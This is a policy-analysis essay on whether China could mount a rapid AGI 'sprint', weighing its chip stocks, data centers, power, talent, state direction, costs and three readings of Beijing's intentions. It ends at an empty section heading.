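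China's chips are unusually varied. ChinaTalk's count includes several generations of Nvidia chips, two Huawei models, and chips from nine other Chinese designers. Different makers' chips need different software, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

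There is some evidence of progress. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the chips were as powerful as Huawei's 910B or 910C, the cluster was equal to about 17,000 to 38,000 H100s. That would be an achievement, but it is only 1 or 2 percent of the compute inside China.

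Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, and a system due at the end of 2026 is supposed to link 8,192, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. All 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed at the same time. In the larger Huawei system, distant chips share connections that may become congested, so performance depends on how well the software places related work on nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well this works.

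Connecting separate sites is harder. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post on Introl's company blog, describes a Chinese network that joins 40 cities and supposedly reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. Distance alone isn't a serious obstacle, because a signal crosses 1,243 miles of optical fiber in about 10 milliseconds, while a large training step can take several seconds.

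The amount of data is a bigger problem. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, produces two terabytes of updates in every step. A link of one terabit per second would need 16 seconds to send them. Engineers can compress the updates or send them less often, though the model may then learn less from each step. The 98 percent figure may be accurate for some kinds of work, but it is unlikely to hold for the largest training runs.

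The owners also need their chips to serve customers. They might be able to afford an interruption to their AI services, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. But many of the same chips probably also run search engines, shopping sites and video recommendations, which are worth far more to the owners than AI services are.

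All of this matters less because a sprinting country needs only a few large clusters for its biggest training runs and can use the rest of its chips where they are. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Researchers can run experiments at many sites at once, and chips poorly suited to training can generate training data.

China is weak in large clusters too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. A job that took Colossus 2 a week would take Horinger about 14 weeks.

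### Empty buildings

China has many data centers that a sprint might use. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, counts 633 large ones in 2023, along with 14 national supercomputing centers. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, mentions reports that many Chinese AI data centers are unused. The evidence is thin and doesn't show whether the unused sites hold idle chips or hardly any chips.

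A site full of idle chips could start work within days or weeks, while an empty one has only space, cooling and a power connection. Reported occupancy suggests that about a quarter of the racks in the Horinger area are empty. Those racks would be useful if China suddenly got more chips, such as the H200s from Hong Kong. 600,000 H200s would need about 650 megawatts at the power use of OpenAI's data centers, almost four times what Horinger has now.

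### How long new capacity takes

Horinger is a good guide to how quickly China can build. Workers began clearing land in October 2023. The first AI building opened 20 months later, and the site reached 81,000 H100-equivalents after 34 months. Buildings there have taken about two years on average from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation, and a similar Huawei building in Wuhu took about 18 months. Epoch allows three months to install servers in a finished building.

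A three-year sprint could therefore fill existing buildings in its first year, but would get little from new ones before the sprint's second half. A crash program might go faster by working on many sites at once and skipping approvals. Horinger has cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, and at that price a site with a million of them would cost about $79 billion.

Chip production is slower to expand. A new chip plant usually takes several years to build and bring up to good yields, so the plants that could supply a sprint before 2029 mostly exist already or are under construction. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly. Epoch cites estimates that CXMT will go from starting 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Finished AI chips follow about five months later.

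The government could speed this up by giving HBM priority over ordinary memory. HBM takes about 9 percent of CXMT's wafers this year, so the company could in principle make much more of it by making less memory for phones and computers. It would still need equipment for stacking the memory chips, and enough of the stacks would have to work. Epoch calculates that even if China greatly expanded its memory industry and used 30 percent of it for HBM by the end of 2030, Huawei's output that year would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

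### Electricity

Electricity is the part of a sprint that China could supply most easily. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice as much as OpenAI's data centers. At that rate, all the AI chips now in China would need about 4 gigawatts, or about 0.1 percent of the country's generating capacity of more than 3,000 gigawatts. Even at Horinger's efficiency, the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have needed only 42 gigawatts.

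A national power shortage is unlikely to stop a sprint, which would need only a small part of China's generating capacity. Much of that capacity is wind and solar power that isn't always available, and factories and homes need most of the rest, but enough should remain for a sprint. A new data center may still have to wait for a power line. Cheap and plentiful power lets China tolerate inefficient chips, although it can't make up for chips China doesn't have.

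American power shortages could help China more than its own power surplus does. *US vs China* argues that power limits how fast the United States can add compute but doesn't limit China in the same way. If shortages cut American growth to 1.8-fold a year, the rate China could reach in 2026 with the H200s, the gap would stop widening. This hasn't happened yet, since world compute was still growing 2.6-fold a year in Epoch's latest count.

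### Is a surge credible?

Optimists about a Chinese surge emphasize power and central direction. China can build large sites quickly and has put state money behind computing networks for years. Huawei is also good at making large systems out of weak chips. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, when it may have mastered the most advanced chipmaking machines.

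Skeptics reply that none of this matters without chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is too pessimistic if it refers to Huawei's total production, which Epoch puts at one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's this year, but about right for chips with Chinese-made HBM. The Council also estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, so it thinks American policy could remove the limit. Brookings likewise expects Chinese developers to stay behind on compute unless export controls or China's chip industry change significantly.

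The skeptics have the better evidence about a three-year sprint starting now. China could probably assemble enough compute for an impressive first year, perhaps comparable to the research effort of one leading American company. It would then fall further behind every month unless it got far more foreign chips or the Americans slowed down. The optimists' case is better for a sprint in the 2030s, but a country that hedges can't choose when the warning to start sprinting will come.

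Several measurements would show which side is right:

- **The largest training run on Chinese chips.** The number of chips matters, and so does the share of their theoretical speed that the run achieves. A frontier-scale run on 100,000 Huawei chips at a normal share would answer most of the doubts about software and networking.
- **CXMT's output of working HBM.** If it runs well ahead of current estimates, Huawei's production could grow much faster than Epoch expects.
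- **The H200s in Hong Kong.** Their arrival on the mainland would raise the stock inside China by up to a third.
- **What unused data centers contain.** A count of idle chips would be much more useful than a count of empty buildings.
- **How Chinese companies use their chips now.** If research already takes 40 percent of their compute, a move to 60 percent would increase it by only half. If it takes 15 percent, the same move would quadruple it.

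## Whether the people and the state could be mobilized

A sprint also needs engineers who can train very large models, and a government that can direct them, their employers and a lot of money toward one goal. China has many AI researchers, and its government has decades of practice with national technology campaigns. It is less clear how many of those researchers have worked near the frontier, or whether a system that is good at copying a known machine would also do well in a race to AGI.

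### Why a follower has to do its own research

Governments that try to save money by having their researchers read the leaders' papers and train nothing large until the sprint begins will tend to fail, for a reason Cohen and Levinthal explained in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). A company's absorptive capacity is its ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. Companies get this ability largely as a by-product of their own research, so a company that does no research can't make much use of anyone else's.

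In Cohen and Levinthal's model, the knowledge a company gains is:

z = M + γ(θR + T)

- M is the company's own research.
- R is its competitors' research, and θ is the share of it that leaks out.
- T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research.
- γ is absorptive capacity, from 0 to 1.

The key assumption is that γ rises with M. Suppose competitors do 100 units of research, half of it leaks out, and universities add 10. A follower that does 10 units of its own research and has a γ of 0.8 gains 58 units of knowledge, 48 of them from other people. If it cuts its own research to 2 and γ falls to 0.3, it gains only 20. It has saved 8 units of research and lost 38 of knowledge. (These numbers are illustrative.)

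The harder outside knowledge is to use, the more γ depends on a company's own research. Outside knowledge about training very large models seems hard to use, because a paper can describe a method without conveying what engineers learned from weeks of failed runs. DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei chips is an example.

Cohen and Levinthal also warned that if a company stops investing in a fast-moving field, it may never get back in, because it can no longer tell which new developments matter. A hedger therefore has to keep training models near the frontier throughout the wait, even at a loss. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock*, if its skills decayed until knowledge reached it half as fast, it would need about three more months to catch up.

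AI may weaken this argument. If a downloadable model can write training code and diagnose a failed run, a country can gain some absorptive capacity without training its own experts. But the leaders' internal models would presumably be better at both tasks.

### China's AI workforce

Digital Science, a research analytics company, counted roughly 30,000 active AI researchers in China in 2025, about three times the American number. The count comes from publications, so it misses many people at American companies that now publish little. Yu (2026) reports in *China's Approach to AI* that half of the world's top-tier AI researchers in 2025 were born in China.

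Many leading AI researchers who studied in China work elsewhere. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* covers researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47 percent had done their first degree in China but only 28 percent worked there, up from 11 percent in 2019. Of the top 2 percent, 12 percent worked in China and 57 percent in the United States. Few of those who have settled in America seem to go back. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025.

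China depends less on returnees than it used to. Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of about 200 authors of DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. For a sprint, a few hundred people who have trained a frontier-class model are worth more than many thousands of graduates who haven't. Most of these people work for private companies. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, notes that much of China's elite AI talent emerged after ChatGPT, mainly at technology giants and startups.

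Since earlier this year, some leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed Chinese government approval to travel abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), the requirement isn't a complete ban, and it's unclear whether it covers every restricted person's family, but Beijing plans to add more people over time. Separate rules that took effect on September 15 let the government stop citizens from leaving the country if they endanger "industrial or technological security," according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

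Whatever their purpose, the approvals would help with a sprint, because they keep key people in the country and require officials to know who those people are. They place little burden on the state, but researchers lose some of the conferences and visits through which they learn what other laboratories are doing. InternetUA notes that ambitious people may now decide to leave early in their careers, before they are important enough for anyone to stop them.

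### How the state directs technology

China's leaders call their method for national technology campaigns the "new whole-nation system." Under the original system, state institutes acting on government orders produced nuclear weapons in the 1960s and a satellite in 1970. In the new version, the Communist Party still picks the targets, but companies do much of the work and markets are supposed to supply some of the money.

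The clearest recent example is China's attempt to build extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, runs the wider chip strategy, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and institutes with thousands of engineers.

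The project recruited retired Chinese-born engineers from ASML, some of whom work under false names. A broader drive to recruit chip experts working abroad offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components while cameras record their desks.

The prototype generates the right light but hadn't made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. The government is aiming for one in 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Even 2030 would be fast, since ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips. But a working chip in 2030 would be too late for a three-year sprint that began today, and mass production would come well after that.

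More recent announcements haven't changed this picture much. A Shanghai startup has presented an EUV light source and promises to commercialize it in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Kim Hyung-joon, points out that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results, so outsiders have reason to discount the announcements. This pressure is also a problem for Beijing, which has to rely on the same kind of reports to judge whether it is really able to sprint.

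China is further along with older lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that production of a Chinese design has begun. But China makes only about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Chinese companies do much better in tools that etch circuits or deposit thin layers of material. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that the flagship Chinese lithography machine relies on German lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

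The state has funded much of this industry. The national chip fund has raised about 690 billion yuan in three rounds since 2014 and invested in the chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker YMTC. In 2023, SMIC made an advanced phone chip for Huawei without EUV machines, which many American officials hadn't expected so soon. The fund has also wasted money, and in 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained several of its managers.

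### What the law allows

China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the government requisition private property and direct companies' production, but only after the legislature's standing committee declares a mobilization in response to a national security threat. Using it to take over data centers for AGI would alarm observers. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work, which is different from building models.

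Beijing rarely needs emergency powers because it controls permits, bank loans and state purchasing, and companies generally follow its informal advice. Yu says officials have steered state-linked data centers away from Nvidia and guaranteed a minimum level of demand for Chinese chips. Beijing also ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company.

These cases show that the government can stop companies from doing things and tell them what to buy. They are weaker evidence that it can make a laboratory invent something, which a sprint also requires. Orders work well for tasks like collecting chips from their owners, but they can't make researchers think of better training methods.

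### What the Five-Year Plan says

China's plan for 2026 to 2030 is the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). The mention is brief. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises to encourage AI agents, robotics and several other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI," but sets no date or budget for exploring general AI.

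The plan promises "unconventional measures" for priorities such as chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but not for AI. The next part of the chapter lists AI with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy as a frontier field in which the government will strengthen its efforts.

Several smaller commitments would be useful in a sprint:

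- feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" AI computing clusters
- nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power
- a special mechanism for assigning talented people to major tasks
- AI research teams that cut across fields and are organized around particular tasks

All of these also suit a government that only wants its AI industry to work better. An essay in The Wire China, published before the plan, found no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI, and the plan doesn't announce one either. The plan doesn't establish what China's leaders intend, but it does show that they have aimed their extraordinary measures at the chip shortage, which would also be the main limit on a sprint.

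### What a sprint would cost

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each peaked at about 0.4 percent of American GDP, the figure Levin and Maas used for a sprint. China's GDP is more than 140 trillion yuan, according to EUCLERA's translation, so the same share would be about 560 billion yuan a year. That is about $78 billion at the rate Reuters used, 7.14 yuan to the dollar.

| Spending | US dollars | Share of China's GDP |
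|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute budget, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.26% |
| Meta's capital spending, 2025 | $72 billion | 0.37% |
| One peak year at the Manhattan or Apollo share | $78 billion | 0.4% |
| All research and development in China | $549 billion | 2.8% |
| AI spending by four American companies, 2026 | $650 billion | 3.3% |

A project on the scale of Apollo would thus cost China about as much as Meta alone invested last year. Matching the four American companies would cost more than China spends on all research and development. China wouldn't have to match them dollar for dollar, because much of the companies' spending goes to serving customers, and engineers and buildings are cheaper in China. Even so, spending 0.4 percent of GDP is no longer enough to gain a commanding position in AI.

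China could afford several times that amount for a few years, but it would struggle to find enough chips to spend it on. At the unit cost of Huawei's data center in Horinger, $78 billion would pay for almost a million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's entire 2026 output of about 880,000.

### Two companies that started late

Two American companies have recently tried something like a sprint. One is xAI, which Elon Musk announced in July 2023 with a founding team from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading laboratories. It raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. In Memphis, it turned a disused appliance factory into a data center called Colossus, which xAI says had 100,000 Nvidia chips running after 122 days. Doubling the number of chips took another 92 days. In February 2025, 19 months after Musk announced the company, xAI's Grok 3 model topped a popular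 ranking based on users' preferences.

xAI didn't keep its lead. It raised another $20 billion in January 2026, and SpaceX bought it the following month, by which time half of its 12 founders had left. It has the world's largest AI data center in Colossus 2, but by October 2026 its models were no longer at the top of the index published by Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, according to Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*.

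Meta had run a respected AI laboratory for more than a decade, but its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025. That June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new laboratory, and reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each. Offers of that size would be over a hundred times the largest signing bonus Reuters found in China's chip recruitment drive.

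Meta's new laboratory released its first model on April 8, 2026, a little over nine months after the laboratory's launch (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). In September, Meta said it had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley, 2026). A larger model followed on October 12. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt its methods from scratch over 14 months and trained the model in a gigawatt-scale data center. The stronger version scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The index emphasizes agents and coding, so the gap may be larger in other areas. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 a month after Meta's October release.

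These cases are encouraging for a hedger. A well-funded latecomer can get close to the frontier in 15 to 20 months, and can fill an existing building with chips in four. The Chinese government could probably build as fast as xAI if it had the chips, since it can speed up permits and power lines. Horinger took 34 months to reach a smaller size, but its builders started from bare ground.

The rest of what the two companies did would be hard for China to copy. Both could buy as many Nvidia chips as they could pay for, and they hired people who already knew how the leaders worked. China can do neither on the same scale. It can try to attract Chinese researchers home, as it did with ASML's engineers, but it would be bidding against companies like Meta. Seven of the 11 researchers Meta named when it launched its new laboratory were born in China.

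Two successes are also a biased sample. Meta spent heavily on AI before 2025 too and still fell behind. Neither company has stayed ahead of the leaders, as a country would need to if AGI gave the winner a decisive advantage. In the earlier example of a sprint, a government took 12 months to catch up once it had built what it lacked. Meta's experience suggests that 12 months is optimistic for a country with fewer chips.

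### Whether to merge the laboratories

A government that orders a sprint may want to merge its best laboratories. China has many, each with a limited supply of chips, and they repeat much of one another's work. Critics object that a forced merger would slow everyone down. Researchers would spend months adjusting to new managers and reconciling incompatible software, some of the best would leave, and the country would have fewer independent teams trying different approaches, so one team's failure would be less likely to be offset by another's success.

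Some Chinese history supports the critics. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin 2026) recounts how engineers founded the country's first private computer company in 1984 and quickly overtook state-led efforts to write software for Chinese characters. Yu sums up today's system with the official slogan "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." On this account, Chinese AI has done well because the state provides power, chips and talent and lets companies compete.

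Mergers can work, though. Google combined its two AI labs in April 2023 and announced its Gemini model that December. But Google already owned both labs, and the first Gemini roughly matched a rival model that was nine months old.

The critics' best argument is that a merger would lose time. Suppose it stops useful work for nine months. In a three-year sprint, the merged laboratory would have to work a third faster than the separate ones for the remaining 27 months to break even. In an 18-month sprint, it would have to work twice as fast. Adding staff won't easily double the pace, because under the rule of thumb in Cotra's estimate, progress rises with the square root of researchers' work. Doubling the pace therefore takes four times as much work if computing power stays the same.

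A government could get most of the benefit of merging the laboratories by keeping them separate, giving the largest share of the chips to whichever is doing best, and requiring all of them to share results. The Five-Year Plan already favors a similar approach for key technologies, with open competitions and "race-track" selection between rival teams. The Manhattan Project also pursued several methods of making bomb material in parallel.

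In a sprint, secrecy may do more damage than merging laboratories. Chinese laboratories learn a great deal from one another because they publish their methods and release their models. Huawei keeps its chip teams from knowing what the others are working on. If a sprint isolated AI researchers in the same way, each laboratory would have much less outside work to learn from.

### What a middle power can keep ready

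Most countries can't prepare for a sprint of their own. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) argues that no country except the United States and China can realistically secure every part of the AI supply chain, however much it spends. The others have to choose whom to depend on and on what terms, which Späth calls "managed dependency." They can still get AI that is good enough for most strategic purposes, because open models have followed the frontier within months.

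Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer when it opened in 2025, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, roughly a twentieth of what xAI's Colossus started with. A country in this position can at most prepare to join someone else's sprint or to adopt the results quickly.

Skilled people are the cheapest resource to keep ready. A few hundred engineers who adapt open models and test frontier ones would enable a government to understand a warning and use what others release. Britain's AI Security Institute already does some of this work. Without such a team, a government would have to rely on AI companies' own descriptions of their models.

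Computing power is harder to secure. A government can prepare sites with power connections and sign contracts that give it priority access to rented chips in an emergency. It should prefer chips on its own soil, since a foreign supplier can cut off remote access overnight. Even with domestic chips, it would still need the manufacturer's software updates and spare parts.

A middle power also needs something to offer a larger partner in return for being let in. The Netherlands has ASML, which gives it more influence than any data center it could afford would. Other countries can offer cheap electricity, useful data or trusted testing. Middle powers would do better to negotiate terms before a sprint starts, because a partner that is already racing has little reason to be generous.

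Finally, a government can keep copies of the best open models, which no one can take back, but the copies would soon fall behind. At a steady pace of progress, a model that is six months behind the frontier today would be 18 months behind after a year without a replacement. Späth's argument that middle powers can manage without frontier laboratories therefore depends on others continuing to publish their models, and a country sprinting toward AGI would have good reason to stop publishing its own.

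## Three readings of China's position: not racing, hedging, racing quietly

China's laboratories, chips and state machinery would all be useful in a sprint, but this doesn't show what Beijing intends to do with them. Analysts who agree on most of the facts interpret them in three ways:

- **Not racing:** China's leaders see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and would spend about as much on it if AGI were impossible.
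- **Hedging:** The leaders doubt that AGI would be decisive, but they pay something extra to keep the option to sprint.
- **Racing quietly:** China is trying to reach AGI as fast as it can, and it trails because it lacks chips. In a stronger version of this reading, the state also hides part of the effort.

More than one reading can be right, because the party leadership, ministries, companies and scholars don't all want the same thing. For example, a company founder can race toward AGI even if the government has little interest in it.

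### Not racing

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* stated this view in its title in September 2025. The fullest case for it is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from May 2026, which relies mainly on official documents. AI Plus, the government's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. Transformer also notes that Zhipu, whose leaders want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

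Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its "economic, political and social goals, five years from now." In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Sheehan said that Americans fit every safety incident and every solved math problem into a story about how close AGI is, while China's leaders look at the same events without that conclusion in mind. He still thinks AI is "far and away" the technology they care about most.

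Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, similarly called the competition a marathon with a blurred finish line (Ma, 2026, *As Generative AI Speeds Up, How to Guard Against New Challenges*). Wu thinks the winner will be the country that spreads AI through its economy most efficiently, rather than the one that makes a breakthrough.

The official documents are weaker evidence that China is not racing than they appear. AI Plus is a plan for putting AI to use, so a government with a separate interest in AGI could easily leave AGI out of it. The budget comparison shows how much Zhipu could raise, and a company short of money may still be racing. The lack of centralized computing power is better evidence because a government would find it hard to centralize computing power secretly. It would have to take chips from many companies, whose customers would notice.

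### Hedging

Few analysts argue outright that Beijing is hedging. The case for hedging rests on the same facts as the case that China is not racing, plus spending that would be harder to explain if China's leaders dismissed AGI. China has several laboratories within months of the frontier, a state drive to make its own chips, and public funds that share AI companies' risk. A government that was sure AGI would never matter could let its companies use older models and spend more on applications.

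Webster comes closest to arguing explicitly that China is hedging. Webster divides observers into sprinters, who expect AGI soon; marathoners, who expect AI to spread sector by sector; and skeptics. In Webster's view, Chinese policy arguably endorses the marathon, which is "a natural hedge" because a country can scale its efforts up or down as it learns more. Webster adds that a marathoner could also prepare for a sprint, for example by laying the groundwork for a huge AGI data center, and speculates that China may be considering this for its "Beijing Military City" complex.

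*As AI Grows Stronger, What Do We Need More?* (Yang Jianlei, 2026), published in a sister journal of the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, combines doubt about AGI with ambition. Yang insists that AI is a tool of production, not a "digital life" with a mind of its own. That part of the essay supports the view that China isn't racing.

But Yang also worries that China has grown used to "follower-style innovation," meaning its engineers improve on approaches others have pioneered. Yang says China must now work out how to move from following to leading, and wants the whole-nation system to support long, risky basic research. Yang hopes pressure from chip controls will push China toward methods that need less computing power and electricity, instead of toward matching American spending.

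A hedger might think this way, but every part of it also has an ordinary explanation. Export controls threaten any industry that depends on computing, so China would want its own chips even without AGI as a goal. Private investors pay for much of the work at the leading laboratories. Neither Webster nor Yang describes a trigger, which a deliberate hedge would need. The hedging reading fits the evidence well, but mostly because it predicts a mixture of caution and ambition, which many governments without a hedging strategy would also show.

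### Racing quietly

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another of Thompson's interviewees, admits he is an outlier in thinking that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot say AGI is their goal. Other companies have told investors that they are pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves. A leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed to building AGI.

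According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea." Researchers in Shenzhen have also built AscendGYM, a test of how well AI writes kernels, the small programs that control a chip's basic calculations, for Huawei's Ascend chips. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter Import AI, thinks this will help China pursue its own form of self-improvement. Better kernels would allow the same chips to support more research, including work on improving kernels further.

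These ambitions aren't new. An older study by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described work at about 30 Chinese organizations that China saw as moving toward general AI. In August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment found that China's leaders were acutely concerned about falling further behind and were pushing hard to catch up in advanced AI. With about a seventh of America's computing power, China might look relaxed about AGI even though it is going as fast as it can.

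The evidence is strong for companies but much weaker for the state. Liang was speaking to investors, who like ambitious goals. Chorzempa also thinks the laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can build on American work on alignment and security. If so, they probably see some value in coming second.

Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips are the biggest problem for the view that China is racing quietly, because they make little sense if Beijing expects AGI in two years. A government that expected it in ten years might limit imports to protect Huawei, since Washington could cut off foreign chips at any time. The limits are strong evidence against a two-year race but only weak evidence against a ten-year one.

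Very little public evidence supports the stronger version, in which the state hides its effort. Webster cites China scholar Julian Gewirtz for the possibility that Beijing is secretly committed to reaching AGI before the United States, but finds little public sign that the state thinks AGI is close enough to need extreme measures. People have also made this claim for their own benefit. Transformer recounts that Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" while asking for billions in public funding for OpenAI. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

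### What Chinese companies and officials mean by AGI

Part of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI," a much milder phrase. Transformer cites this ambiguity and the cautious wording of the Five-Year Plan as signs that Beijing isn't committed to AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* accepts the milder translation for a 2017 government plan but rejects it for the 2026 Five-Year Plan, which treats AGI and general-purpose large models as separate tracks, so the term can't simply mean a versatile model. ChinaTalk is probably right about the wording, but the plan promises only to explore AGI, which is far short of deciding to race for it.

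Many Chinese scientists also expect to reach AGI by a different route. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that they tend to imagine it emerging slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden explosion of software. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. China has many robots and few advanced chips, and Qian suspects that each country's idea of AGI reflects what it already has.

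If AGI does come through robots and factories, spreading AI through industry could be part of the race. CSET found that developers in Wuhan, where AI is being built into life across the city, expect data on every kind of human activity to help bring about AGI. Transformer cites adoption policies as evidence against a race, but those policies would look much the same if Beijing shared the developers' view. Most officials probably don't share it, since they have good economic reasons for adoption that don't involve AGI.

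The most useful distinction may be between AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies expect AGI but not superintelligence. A founder with this view could sincerely try to build AGI without believing that the first company or country to reach it would dominate the rest. In terms of Tan's model, the founder would expect the follower to get a large share of the value, and so would have little reason to rush.

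A company can announce that it is building AGI and still be content to follow a few months behind, so such announcements are poor evidence of a race. An announcement that it expects superintelligence soon would be stronger evidence, because that belief makes second place look dangerous.

jacquesthibs notes that the view could change quickly. Zhipu's plan for a self-training model would test the process that many Americans expect to lead to superintelligence. If it worked, Chinese engineers would learn about self-improvement from their own systems, without relying on Anthropic's redacted reports.

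### What the party leadership has said

The Five-Year Plan is the most authoritative document from 2026. AI appears in it 52 times, about five times as often as in the previous plan (VandeHei, 2026, *Inside China's mind on AI*). Nearly all of the AI content concerns computing power, industry and adoption, while AGI gets a single clause with no date or budget. This is slightly more than one would expect if the leadership had no interest in AGI, and much less than if AGI were the country's main goal.

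At a conference in Shanghai on July 17, Xi Jinping compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to *Let the AI Steed Run Both Fast and Steady* (2026), a commentary on Qiushi's website. The commentary says that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is a gamble. Xi also said that AI must always remain under human control. All three readings fit a leader who wants rapid progress without losing control.

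Other writing in Qiushi treats AI as a strategic priority, but also as a tool. In *Accurately Grasping the AI Frontier and Competitive Landscape* (2026), Yu Xiaohui, who runs a state research institute on information technology, calls the faster development of AI a "strategic question" for China and notes that Xi has twice led Politburo study sessions on AI. Two months later, the journal published *Let Technology Forever Be a Human Tool* (2026) under the pen name Wen Ping. It also describes AI as a strategic technology. We can't infer much from the word "strategic", since the party also uses it for technologies that nobody expects to be decisive.

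Xi's meetings with Donald Trump add little evidence about which reading is correct. When Trump visited Beijing in May, they agreed to begin government talks on AI, the first since May 2024. In September, shortly before they met again, Beijing rejected American calls to slow AI development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). After another meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails," and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting gave few details.

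Talks commit a government to little, so one with any of the three strategies might agree to them. The refusal to slow down is a little more informative, because a government that didn't care about the frontier would lose little from a slowdown there and might gain time to catch up. But Beijing may have refused because it distrusted the offer, or because it feared the limits would spread to the models its factories use.

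### What ministries and scholars think

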